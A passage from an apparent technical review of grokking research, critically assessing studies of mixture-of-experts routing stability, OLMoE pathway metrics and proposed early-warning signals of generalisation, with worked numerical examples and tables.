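In *Uncertainty-Aware Routing for Principled Alignment with MoE Dynamics*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) also see a conflict between specialisation and pressure for even load. They divide router training into exploration, symmetry breaking and stabilisation. None of these researchers claims that stabilisation must coincide with generalisation.

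### Stable routers in overfitted models

Jha and colleagues' study of repeated data provides the clearest evidence so far that a router can settle both in models that generalise well and in models that generalise badly. They trained language models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, the largest of which had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Models of the same size processed the same number of tokens, about 20 per active parameter, and differed only in how many of those tokens were distinct. For example, a model trained on 1.6 billion tokens could make one pass over 1.6 billion distinct tokens or 32 passes over 50 million. The main experiments went up to 1,024 passes.

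The table shows averages over five seeds for the smallest size. The mixture-of-experts model has 64 experts per layer and uses four for each token.

| Model | Passes over the data | Training loss | Average loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

After 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts model had reduced its training loss much further than the dense model had, so it had fitted the repeated text more closely while getting worse at predicting other text. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles, and for models trained on four times as many tokens.

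To measure routing stability, Jha and colleagues ran each checkpoint on the same 16,384 tokens of unseen web text and recorded every token's top expert in each layer. In the smallest models, the share of tokens that kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, 200 steps later, started near chance and reached about 60% by step 400, a tenth of the way through training. It was more than 75% between steps 400 and 600, and above 95% by the end of training.

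Routers settled early even in models that saw every token only once, so settling does not require repetition or overfitting. More repetition made routing slightly more stable up to about 16 to 32 passes, after which stability fell again. In the same models, the evenness of load showed no clear trend except at extreme repetition.

Jha and colleagues suspected that early settling makes overfitting worse. If each expert keeps receiving the same tokens, it learns from only a small part of the data. With 50 million different tokens and four of 64 experts active for each token, an expert with an average load trains repeatedly on only about 3 million tokens, whereas the feed-forward network in a dense model trains on all 50 million.

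The dropout results suggest that this is not the main cause. Dropout greatly reduced overfitting, and with enough of it, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even after 64 passes. Its effect on routing is less clear, because the paper gives conflicting accounts. Stability rises with dropout in an appendix figure, but according to the main text, routing was less fixed with dropout at 64 passes, and according to the conclusion, dropout had no effect. On any of these accounts, dropout reduced overfitting without substantially unsettling the router. If the appendix figure is right, stability rose both with repetition, which makes overfitting worse, and with dropout, which reduces it.

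Jha and colleagues conclude that overfitting depends mainly on the functions the experts learn, and less on which tokens they receive. They switched off one expert at a time in the finished models and measured how much the loss on unseen text rose. Training for 32 passes instead of one made this rise 1.1 times as large in models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. Dropout made it smaller. Adding random noise to the router's input had no clear effect on performance, which is consistent with their conclusion.

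Stability alone therefore cannot show whether a model has generalised. If a router in an arithmetic grokking experiment settled as early as routers do in these language models, most changes in its routing would be over long before test accuracy rose. The few tokens that still changed experts might be important, but an average over all tokens could easily hide them.

### Is the fall in loss at extreme repetition grokking?

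In the same study, the final loss on unseen text rises to a peak and then falls as the number of passes increases. This looks a little like grokking but is not evidence of it, because grokking happens within a single run, and each point on this curve is a separate model trained on a different amount of text.

Models are also unlikely to learn a general rule in the most extreme runs. Jha and colleagues trained their smallest models for about 2¹⁵ and 2²⁰ passes over the data, and the loss levelled off and then seemed to rise again. With a budget of 1.6 billion tokens, 2²⁰ passes leave a training set of about 1,500 tokens, which is shorter than one of the models' usual 2,048-token sequences.

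In a finding closer to grokking, the loss on unseen text also peaked and then fell within individual runs when repetition was high enough. Jha and colleagues describe this as double descent. The fall is a late improvement within one network, but a lower loss need not mean that the network has learned anything general. If the probability of the right next word rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the loss on that word falls from 9.2 to 6.9, although the network may still strongly favour a wrong word. Accuracy would help to show whether the network had learned something general, but it stayed close to chance on nearly all the study's question-answering tasks, even for the largest models.

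The runs may also have been too short for grokking driven by weight decay. The smallest models trained for about 4,000 steps. Even at the highest learning rate and strongest weight decay that Jha and colleagues tried, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by less than half in that time. Weight decay made almost no difference to overfitting in their experiments, but this is weak evidence about its effect in a much longer run.

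The runs in which loss peaks and then falls would be a good place to look for a link between routing and late improvement, but Jha and colleagues do not compare the timing of that fall with changes in routing.

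## What happened to routing in a large language model as its benchmark scores rose?

A router can keep most of its choices while the few that still change gradually alter how inputs are routed among the experts. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, looked for such changes in OLMoE, whose router settled early by most measures. They report that its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) kept rising long after the model had fitted related training text. Over the same period, related inputs came to use more similar sequences of experts. The evidence that this similarity tracks generalisation is weak, because each correlation uses only about five checkpoints, all from the period when scores were rising.

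### What counts as memorised

Li and colleagues used ten OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, spaced about 120,000 steps, or roughly 500 billion training tokens, apart. For each of four domains, they took a benchmark on a related subject and 10,000 samples of OLMoE's training data.

| Domain | Training text | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Web pages on mathematics | A pool of maths problems (DART-Math) |
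| Code | Source code | Programming problems (HumanEval+) |
| Commonsense | Books | CommonsenseQA |
| Chemistry | Wiki pages matching "Organic Chemistry" | College chemistry questions from MMLU |

They also say that each test set has 10,000 samples. But HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and the chemistry benchmark has about 100 questions, so the samples in those two domains cannot all be different questions.

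OLMoE's raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, which makes their answers hard to score, so the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoint before each test. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also used a detection method called Min-K%++ to identify the 10% of test questions that OLMoE was most likely to have seen in training, and discarded them.

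A training sample counts as memorised from step t* if, at every checkpoint t from then on,

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

where ℓ(t) is the sample's average loss per token and T is the last checkpoint. The loss must be low, and it must already be close to its final value. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint.

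This is a much looser standard than the one in arithmetic experiments, where the network gets every training example right. In robustness tests on the chemistry text, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 22%, and at 2.0, about 14%. A model that could recite a passage word for word would have a loss close to 0. The criterion therefore selects fairly predictable text on which the model has stopped improving.

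The model may not have seen that text yet. OLMoE went through its training data little more than once, and by step 5,000 it had processed only about 0.4% of its total tokens. If the samples were spread evenly through training, most of those "memorised" at step 5,000 were new to the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that loss can converge on text the model has not reached, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. Their study therefore measures the delay between predicting one kind of text well and answering a different kind of question, rather than the usual delay between training and test examples of the same task.

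### Local grokking

Li and colleagues grouped the training samples by the checkpoint at which the model memorised them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which it answered them correctly, with at most one later error. To pair the groups, they converted each sample into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the average similarity between every training group and every test group. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

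That pairing does not always match a group with its closest counterpart. Suppose training group A has similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 to test groups 1 and 2, and group B has 0.58 and 0.40. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.13. The algorithm therefore pairs A with 2, although A is more similar to 1.

The paper shows four pairs from mathematics.

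| Training text memorised from step | Matched questions answered correctly from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because generalisation happens at a different time for each group. They conclude that the model takes longer to memorise harder material and then longer to generalise from it. At the level of whole domains, the model memorised many more samples before its benchmark scores rose in mathematics and code than before they rose in commonsense and chemistry. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), they note that accuracy in some domains rose early and later declined, well before much of the training text had converged.

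The way the groups were selected produces much of the grokking-like shape in the curves for these pairs, where training loss is flat and accuracy later rises steeply. A group of questions selected because the model answers them correctly from step 490,000 onwards must improve sharply around that step, and a group of texts selected because their loss stays near its final value must have a flat loss curve.

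Only the delay between the two events could be informative, and it depends on how the training and test groups are matched. Random matching would also put many test groups later than their training groups. The paper does not compare its delays with those from shuffled pairs, so it is unclear how much the matching adds. The selection does not force the delays to get longer down the table, since groups memorised later have less training time left. But four pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the checkpoint spacing means each delay could be wrong by nearly 120,000 steps, which is the entire delay for the first pair.

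Local grokking may still occur. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition, and it learned individual digits in separate bursts. But the digits defined those groups in advance, whereas Li and colleagues defined their groups by when the change happened.

### Measuring the distance between pathways

Li and colleagues define one pathway for each input, such as a passage of text, rather than for each token. For each layer, they average the router's weights over all the input's tokens and rank the experts by average weight. They keep the highest-ranked experts until their combined weight passes 0.7, then join the lists from all 16 layers into one sequence. If expert 3 has an average weight of 0.45 in some layer and expert 1 has 0.30, the list for that layer is "3, 1".

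The pathway distance between two inputs is the Levenshtein distance between their sequences of experts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The example below uses three layers and counts each expert as one symbol.

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at both checkpoints | 3, 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B, at the earlier checkpoint | 3 | 7 | 9 |
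| B, at the later checkpoint | 3 | 7 | 4 |

At the earlier checkpoint, turning A's pathway into B's requires deleting expert 1 and replacing expert 4 with expert 9, so the distance is 2. At the later checkpoint, only the deletion is needed, so the distance falls to 1.

The distance also depends on the order of the experts and the length of the lists. Two inputs with the lists "3, 1" and "1, 3" are two edits apart, although they use the same experts. The lists get longer when the router spreads its weight over more experts. On the chemistry text, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 roughly doubled the distances, from about 340–370 to about 630–680.

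It is unclear what the paper counts as one edit. The distance between two joined sequences cannot exceed the sum of the distances between their parts. The paper's distances for single layers are between about 6 and 16, so the distance for a pathway of 16 layers should be at most about 256, but most of the pathway distances it reports are above 500. The layer figures may count experts while the pathway figures count characters of text. Counting characters would make replacing expert 12 with expert 13 a smaller edit than replacing it with expert 45, although the numbering is arbitrary.

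### Distance fell, after first rising

At step 5,000, most inputs took nearly the same route through OLMoE, so pathway distance was low. It then rose as different inputs began to use different experts. After the model had memorised a group of texts, the distance between their pathways fell again. These changes were small, with the average distance over all four domains staying between about 525 and 555, a range of about 6%.

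Pathway distance was also low when the model had barely begun to learn, so low distance alone does not show that a model has generalised. A developer using it as an indicator would first need to know whether the early rise in distance was over.

The fall in distance also varied by layer. For texts memorised at step 245,000, it was largest in the early layers and smaller in the deeper ones, and distance rose in the final layer. This fits the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that OLMoE's first layer settled much more slowly than the rest, and so had more room to change late in training. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers develop processing that many inputs can share, while the last layer stays flexible for particular tasks. That is plausible, but the distance between lists of experts does not measure what those experts compute.

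The distance between mathematics samples and code samples fluctuated without any steady decline, which is the best evidence that the fall is specific to related texts. If load balancing or shorter expert lists had caused the fall within domains, this distance should have fallen too. However, Li and colleagues tested only one pair of domains.

A second check is less convincing. Li and colleagues measured how evenly the router spread its weight for 141,530 pairs of inputs, and found that this evenness explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance. But pairs differ for many reasons, so a gradual change in evenness could account for a fall of a few per cent in the average distance and still explain little of the variation between pairs.

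### The problem with the consistency measure

The second metric, pathway consistency, concerns one input at a time. Let vₖ be the vector of learned weights behind the router's score for expert k, and gₖ the weight that the router gives to expert k for a particular input. The input's routing embedding in layer ℓ is the weighted sum

e_ℓ = Σ gₖ vₖ

Li and colleagues compare neighbouring layers by the cosine of the angle between their routing embeddings, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. This assumes that the vectors of different routers are comparable, although each layer learns its own. With c_ℓ as the cosine between layers ℓ and ℓ + 1, and L as the number of layers, the printed formula is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

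C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) Σ c_ℓ / max(c)

Suppose an input has three such cosines, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing each by the largest gives 1, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.75, so C is 0.25. Less consistent routing gives a higher C, as Li and colleagues state. Yet they also report that consistency increased during training, and they treat a positive correlation with accuracy as the desirable result.

If the paper's figures follow its printed formula, OLMoE's routing became more erratic as its scores rose, which would contradict one of the paper's main conclusions. The researchers may instead have left out the "1 −" when calculating the figures. The published version has the same formula as the 2025 version, so it does not settle the question. One graph also shows pathway distances of about 0.3 and consistencies of about 685, which fit the other graphs only if the two labels have been swapped.

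Even without the "1 −", C would depend on whether the similarity between neighbouring layers is the same throughout the network, not on how similar they are. If all the cosines are 0.9, each one divided by the largest is 1, so the printed formula gives a C of 0. It also gives 0 if they are all 0.1. Without the "1 −", C would be 1 in both cases.

### Correlations from about five checkpoints

Li and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy with both metrics and with the loss on training and validation text. The table shows Pearson correlations, which are 1 or −1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line.

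| Quantity | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A useful loss measure should fall as accuracy rises, giving a strong negative correlation, but here the correlations are weak or positive. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that pathways track generalisation much better than loss does.

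However, they calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy in each domain had begun a sustained rise. This leaves out the early period, when pathway distance and accuracy were both low, and including it would have weakened the negative correlation. The selection also means that accuracy mostly rose over the chosen period, so any other quantity that moved mostly in one direction would correlate strongly with it. For example, the numbers from 1 to 5 have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with their squares, even though the relationship is not linear.

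The published version does not state how many checkpoints each correlation uses, but its Spearman correlations make it possible to work this out. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. Suppose some quantity rises at every one of n checkpoints, and accuracy also rises except for t separate pairs of checkpoints with equal accuracy. The correlation is then

ρ = √(1 − 6t / (n³ − n))

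This gives exactly the values that appear in the paper.

| Checkpoints | Tied pairs | Spearman correlation | Where the paper reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.9487 | Mathematics and chemistry |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9487 | Mathematics and chemistry |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9747 | Commonsense |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9856 | Code, for consistency |

The signs are negative for pathway distance. The remaining value, −0.9276 for distance in code, also fits six checkpoints with one tie, if one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. The 2025 version supports this estimate, since Li and colleagues say there that one set of fitted lines is based on five checkpoints.

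In mathematics, commonsense and chemistry, both metrics therefore put the checkpoints in the same order as accuracy, apart from ties. If accuracy never fell during those checkpoints, the number of training steps would have ordered them equally well. In chemistry, training loss also has a Spearman correlation of 0.9487, the same as pathway consistency, although a rise in training loss does not indicate generalisation. In the code column, the Spearman values for loss are consistent with five checkpoints and those for the pathway metrics with six, so the comparison may not cover the same period.

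The losses were also at a disadvantage. Validation loss was measured on different datasets from the benchmarks, and in the one case where the paper plots it against accuracy, it stayed close to 2.70 throughout, so it had little chance of tracking accuracy. Its poor result shows that it was a bad indicator in this period, but doesn't show that pathways are a good one.

A stricter test would be to check, across many more checkpoints, whether accuracy rises most in the intervals when pathway distance falls most. Comparing these changes would remove the trend that the two measures share. OLMoE's full set of training checkpoints is public, so other researchers could run this test.

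### Could developers use the metrics during training?

Li and colleagues present the metrics as a way to monitor generalisation with little extra computation and without fine-tuning or benchmark tests. But their evaluation relies on information that a developer would not yet have during training. It uses the final checkpoint to identify the memorised samples and benchmark scores to choose the period for the correlations. A version for use during training could compare each sample's current loss with its loss at recent checkpoints, but the paper does not test one.

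Li and colleagues also trained a second mixture-of-experts model, nanoMoE, with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. They followed 7,857 training samples that another language model had judged to be related to commonsense, over ten checkpoints up to step 50,000. They again report that pathway distance fell and consistency rose after memorisation. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to OLMoE, but parts of the analysis use very little data. One group of samples was memorised at step 45,000, so the reported decline in its pathway distance is based on only two checkpoints.

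Both metrics correlated strongly with nanoMoE's scores on four commonsense benchmarks, with absolute Pearson values between 0.81 and 1.00. Li and colleagues write that they evaluated all ten checkpoints, but several of the Spearman values, such as −0.9 and −0.5, are impossible with ten checkpoints unless some are tied, and are consistent with five. The evidence from the second model therefore has the same weakness as the evidence from the first, because it rests on a few checkpoints from a period when most quantities were probably changing steadily.

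### What the generalisation bound covers

The paper also contains a theorem about why more orderly pathways might help. It gives an upper limit on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model trained on n examples with noisy answers. With probability at least 1 − p,

error ≤ C₁ (λ²/n) yᵀ(H + λI)⁻² y + C₂ σ² (d + ln(1/p)) / n

Here y is the list of training answers, σ² is the amount of noise, λ is the strength of regularisation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and I is the identity matrix. H is a table of similarities between training inputs. Two inputs have high similarity if the router gives weight to the same experts for both and those experts respond to them similarly.

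The quantity d is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit:

d = Σ μᵢ / (μᵢ + λ)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of H, which give the strength of each independent pattern in the table. A smaller d means that the model fits less of the noise.

Suppose there are four inputs and λ is 1. If each input uses its own expert, H has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, all four eigenvalues are 1, and d is 2. If all four use one expert that responds to them identically, every entry of H is 1. The eigenvalues are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, and d falls to 0.8, which reduces the part of the limit that comes from noise.

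The first term of the limit, yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y, can move in the opposite direction. If all four answers are 1, the term is 1 with separate experts and 0.16 with the shared one. If two answers are 1 and two are −1, the term is still 1 with separate experts but rises to 4 with the shared one, because the model can no longer distinguish the inputs. Shared pathways therefore improve the limit when the inputs have similar answers and may worsen it when they do not.

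The theorem cannot explain how OLMoE's routing developed, because it assumes a fixed router. It also assumes lazy training, described by Kumar and colleagues, in which the experts stay close to their starting weights. It can compare two models with different fixed routers, but it does not explain why a router would become more orderly or predict when generalisation would arrive. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to deeper or more varied networks.

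Their experiment on the theorem also used frozen routers. They trained one-layer models with 16 experts on artificial clusters of data, giving each model a different random router, and found that models with a larger pathway distance had a larger effective dimension. This supports the step from pathway distance to effective dimension, but the reported result does not include the models' test error, so the step from effective dimension to generalisation remains theoretical.

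### Other late improvements in language models

Li and colleagues describe their study as the first of grokking in practical language-model pretraining, but others had looked for it on narrower skills. They cite Lv and colleagues, who studied grokking on a copying task in a 162-million-parameter transformer pretrained on 40 billion tokens. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to generalise on artificial reasoning tasks only after extended overfitting.

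These cases are smaller and simpler than OLMoE's, but the delay is easier to interpret in them. Copying is a single skill that researchers can test directly at every checkpoint, whereas a score on college chemistry questions depends on many skills and facts that the model may learn at different times. The reasoning study also includes clear overfitting, which Li and colleagues do not demonstrate in OLMoE. Some runs of Jha and colleagues' models trained on repeated text overfit and then partly recovered, but only in their loss on unseen text.

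OLMoE's pathways and benchmark scores changed during the same long stretch of training. Determining which changed first would require more closely spaced checkpoints, because either could have changed tens of thousands of steps before the other between one checkpoint and the next.

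## Do internal changes come before generalisation?

In small networks that grok, some internal changes come before the rise in test accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for example, excluded loss starts to rise while test accuracy is still flat. This timing is only weak evidence that the changes are linked to generalisation, because memorisation also comes first whenever a network groks. It is not known whether changes in expert routing come before or after generalisation.

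### How thresholds change the lead

Lead time is the number of steps by which an internal change crosses its threshold before test accuracy crosses its own:

lead = t_test − t_internal

A positive lead means the internal change came first. In an invented example, researchers record test accuracy and some internal measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, every 1,000 steps.

| Step | Internal measure | Test accuracy |
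|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 6,000 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 7,000 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 60% |
| 9,000 | 0.65 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 97% |
| 11,000 | 0.85 | 99% |

The lead depends on where the researchers set the two thresholds.

| Threshold for the measure | Threshold for test accuracy | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50% | −3,000 |

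The evaluation interval can also reverse the apparent order of the two changes. Researchers may log accuracy often but calculate internal measures only from saved checkpoints. With checkpoints every 5,000 steps, the measure above would first appear above 0.3 at step 10,000 instead of step 6,000. Test accuracy would still pass 50% at step 8,000, so the internal change would appear to come 2,000 steps after it instead of 2,000 steps before.

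Another problem with setting a threshold as a fraction of a run's own maximum is that the maximum is unknown until the run ends. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) switched to absolute thresholds after a single late outlier made "half of the maximum" useless for one model.

A positive lead supports only the first of these four claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The change comes before generalisation | It comes first in nearly every run, at several reasonable thresholds |
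| It predicts when generalisation will come | Among runs with the same settings, those that change earlier also generalise earlier |
| It predicts whether generalisation will come | It is absent from runs that never generalise |
| It causes generalisation | Producing or blocking it, with little else altered, changes when the network generalises |

### Fourier synchronisation

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) withdraws the main claims of its first version. In that version, Sivasankar claimed that neurons settle on a shared wave before a network groks modular addition, and called this synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* gives the reported lead of synchronisation over grokking as roughly 500 to 3,000 steps, averaging about 1,700.

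The causal claim was based on an experiment that changed weight decay after the neurons had synchronised, but did not alter synchronisation. The significance test was also faulty, because its shuffled comparison data had almost no variation. The current version leaves out the modular-addition results, some of which were inconsistent between tables, so the lead of 1,700 steps can no longer be used as evidence.

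The new experiments use two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 seeds for each. Sivasankar averages each neuron's activity over all inputs that have the same answer, then finds the wave that best fits these averages. The score is

(s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

where R is the number of possible waves and s is the share of neurons that have the most common one. The score is 1 if all neurons share a wave. A network counts as synchronised at 0.5, which takes about half of the neurons.

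Before looking for waves, a researcher must put the answers in some order. For multiplication, the right order is discrete-log order, which lists them as powers of a single number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition in this order. The table shows the average lead when Sivasankar analysed the same neurons with the answers in three different orders.

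| Modulus | Discrete-log order | Natural order (1, 2, 3, …) | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 | −105 | −645 |
| 97 | 1,745 | −789 | −1,029 |
| 113 | 890 | −1,511 | −1,832 |

These averages leave out a few runs that never reached the threshold in the wrong orders. When the score had to stay above 0.5 for 500 steps, the leads in discrete-log order fell to 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps.

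A researcher who chose the wrong order would conclude that the neurons organise after the network groks. The fixed threshold explains part of the difference, since even untrained networks score higher in discrete-log order. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise above the untrained score, discrete-log order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus.

Sivasankar also trained networks on six other tasks, for a total of 180 runs, and 179 of them grokked. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179, and on every task it preceded grokking by longer, on average, than synchronisation did. Training accuracy therefore gave an earlier warning, but all runs of a given task memorised at the same checkpoint, so memorisation time could not be used to predict which of them would grok early.

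### Useful features before correct answers

The output layer of a network may fail to use features that are already good enough to generalise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested for this by fitting a separate output layer to the hidden features at various points in training. They fitted it only on training pairs, scored it on held-out pairs and never installed it in the network. The same threshold can apply to this layer and to the network's own output, because both are measured by accuracy.

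In 20 runs of a one-hidden-layer network on addition modulo 31, the separate output layer first recorded 90% accuracy at update 6,500. The network itself reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The features could therefore support 90% accuracy at least 3,100 updates before the network reached it.

In a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the order was reversed. In all ten runs, the separate output layer reached 50% accuracy after the network did, by a median of 1,200 updates. The layer gave equal weight to all 56 possible frequencies, although the network was using only 7 to 13 of them. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan kept only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data, the separate layer reached 50% accuracy before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates.

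Filtering the network's own scores to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead. In the transformer, the lead therefore came from removing memorised noise rather than from a better output layer. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that memorised answers can hide a circuit as it forms.

### Predicting when a network will generalise

The time of synchronisation hardly predicts the time of grokking. Across the nine tasks, Sivasankar found a Spearman correlation of 0.18 between the two times. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was 549 steps for the grokking time and 1,110 steps for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. Adding the average gap to a run's synchronisation time would therefore predict grokking less accurately than using the average grokking time for every run.

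Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's separate output layer has a similar limitation. In the one-hidden-layer networks, it reached 90% at the same recorded update in every run, although the networks themselves reached 90% at times spread over about 2,000 updates.

Correlations look much stronger when the training settings vary. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) studies the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A always gives a gradient of 1, and batch B gives a gradient equal to the weight. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.9 and then 0.81, while training on B and then A moves it to 0.9 and then 0.8. Dividing the difference, 0.01, by the product of the two initial step sizes, 0.1 × 0.1, gives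 a defect of 1. If both gradients were constant, the defect would be 0.

One of Xu's tasks is SCAN, which turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other is to track how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before test accuracy in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 such runs on brackets. For SCAN, Xu fitted the formula

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network grokked. The fit is close, but the learning rates differed so much that t ranged from about 1,700 to 115,000 steps. A lower learning rate slows down almost everything in a network, so strong correlations are easy to get. The formula also fails at the slow end. At 115,000 steps it gives a lead of about 140,000, which would put the rise in the defect before the start of training.

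Some measures that correlate with the time of grokking can be calculated without looking inside the network. Ootani calculated in advance how differently each version of an addition task encodes its two input digits. This measure had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 with the time of grokking, depending on the size of the network.

Howe provides better evidence that an internal change can predict timing, though not from a grokking task. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and recorded when each one learned to continue a repeated passage. This ability depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. When that head formed had a correlation of 0.977 with when the ability appeared, and the head formed a median of 975 steps earlier.

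A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A useful forecast therefore needs both a good ranking and a long lead. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long.

### Runs that never generalise

Howe, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to predict whether a network would grok from its loss curve alone, using oscillations in the loss early in training. If this works, it could save computation because researchers could stop runs that are not expected to grok, but it does not predict when the other runs will generalise.

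To test any such signal, researchers need runs that fail. Many studies have few or none.

| Measure | Evidence from runs that never generalised |
|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Did not rise in Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay |
| Narrowing of the weight matrices | Also occurred, but more slowly, in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* |
| Fourier synchronisation | Hardly tested, since only one of Sivasankar's 180 runs failed to grok |
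| Separate output layer | Not tested in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's 20 main runs, which all generalised |
| Commutator defect | Grew to 30–50 times its starting level in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* |
| Routing stability | High in Jha and colleagues' overfitted language models |

The result for the commutator defect weakens the case for using it as an alarm. Xu counts the defect as having risen once it exceeds both ten times its starting level and an absolute value of 20. The runs that did not generalise met the first condition easily, so only the second could have prevented false alarms.

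Howe tested forecasts more strictly, on 466 grokking runs. Each forecasting method could raise one alarm per run, with false alarms on no more than 5% of the runs that never generalised. On images of handwritten digits, a method that combined several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. But it relied partly on the weight norm, and most of the warning time disappeared when the training method changed so that the norm no longer tracked generalisation.

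On modular arithmetic, no forecasting method kept false alarms to 5%. Some runs that could not generalise showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed just before generalising. Another measure, based on the spectrum of the network's internals, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* also cautions against treating its spectral method as a reliable predictor in all training settings.

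Howe's language experiments suggest a partial remedy for false alarms. In one language, looking at the previous token was useful even without repeated passages. The attention head therefore formed in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented the model from learning to continue such passages, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring an early sign of the ability itself as well as the attention head eliminated all ten false alarms. This works only if researchers already know which ability to look for.

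Sensitivity to rounding also limits how well any early signal can predict success. In Ootani's experiments, changing how the computer rounded its calculations switched the outcome for 16–19% of seeds. The two versions of each of these runs would probably look almost identical early in training. A signal that gave both versions the same prediction would be wrong about one of them, so its overall error rate would be at least about 8%.

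### Early changes that are not causes

Leon summarises a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which the first change inside the network was not necessary for generalisation, but a later one did matter. The study compared two properties, neural collapse and relative flatness. Neural collapse means that the internal vectors for all examples of a class converge to nearly the same point. Relative flatness means that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, after correcting for the scale of the weights.

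Neural collapse could appear during memorisation, well before the network generalised, but networks still generalised when Han and colleagues suppressed it. Relative flatness changed sharply only as generalisation began, so it gave little or no warning. Yet preventing flat solutions delayed generalisation, including in some settings where there would otherwise have been no delay.

Neural collapse can accompany memorisation, so it would probably also appear in networks that memorise and never generalise. The flatness result is better evidence of a cause of generalisation, although a method that prevents flat solutions may also interfere with training in other ways.

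Xu found that increasing the commutator defect made networks grok about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on brackets, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. A stronger increase made training on SCAN unstable.

In all three kinds of task, networks grokked later or not at all when Xu suppressed the part of the gradient perpendicular to the main direction of training. This is weaker evidence about the defect itself, because removing part of the gradient also removes information the network needs for learning.

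### Changes that continue after generalisation

Some internal changes are still under way when test accuracy rises, so a measurement at that moment can be misleading. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* examines the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. The calculation is similar to the one for the effective number of experts, but it uses each direction's share of the variation instead of each expert's share of tokens.

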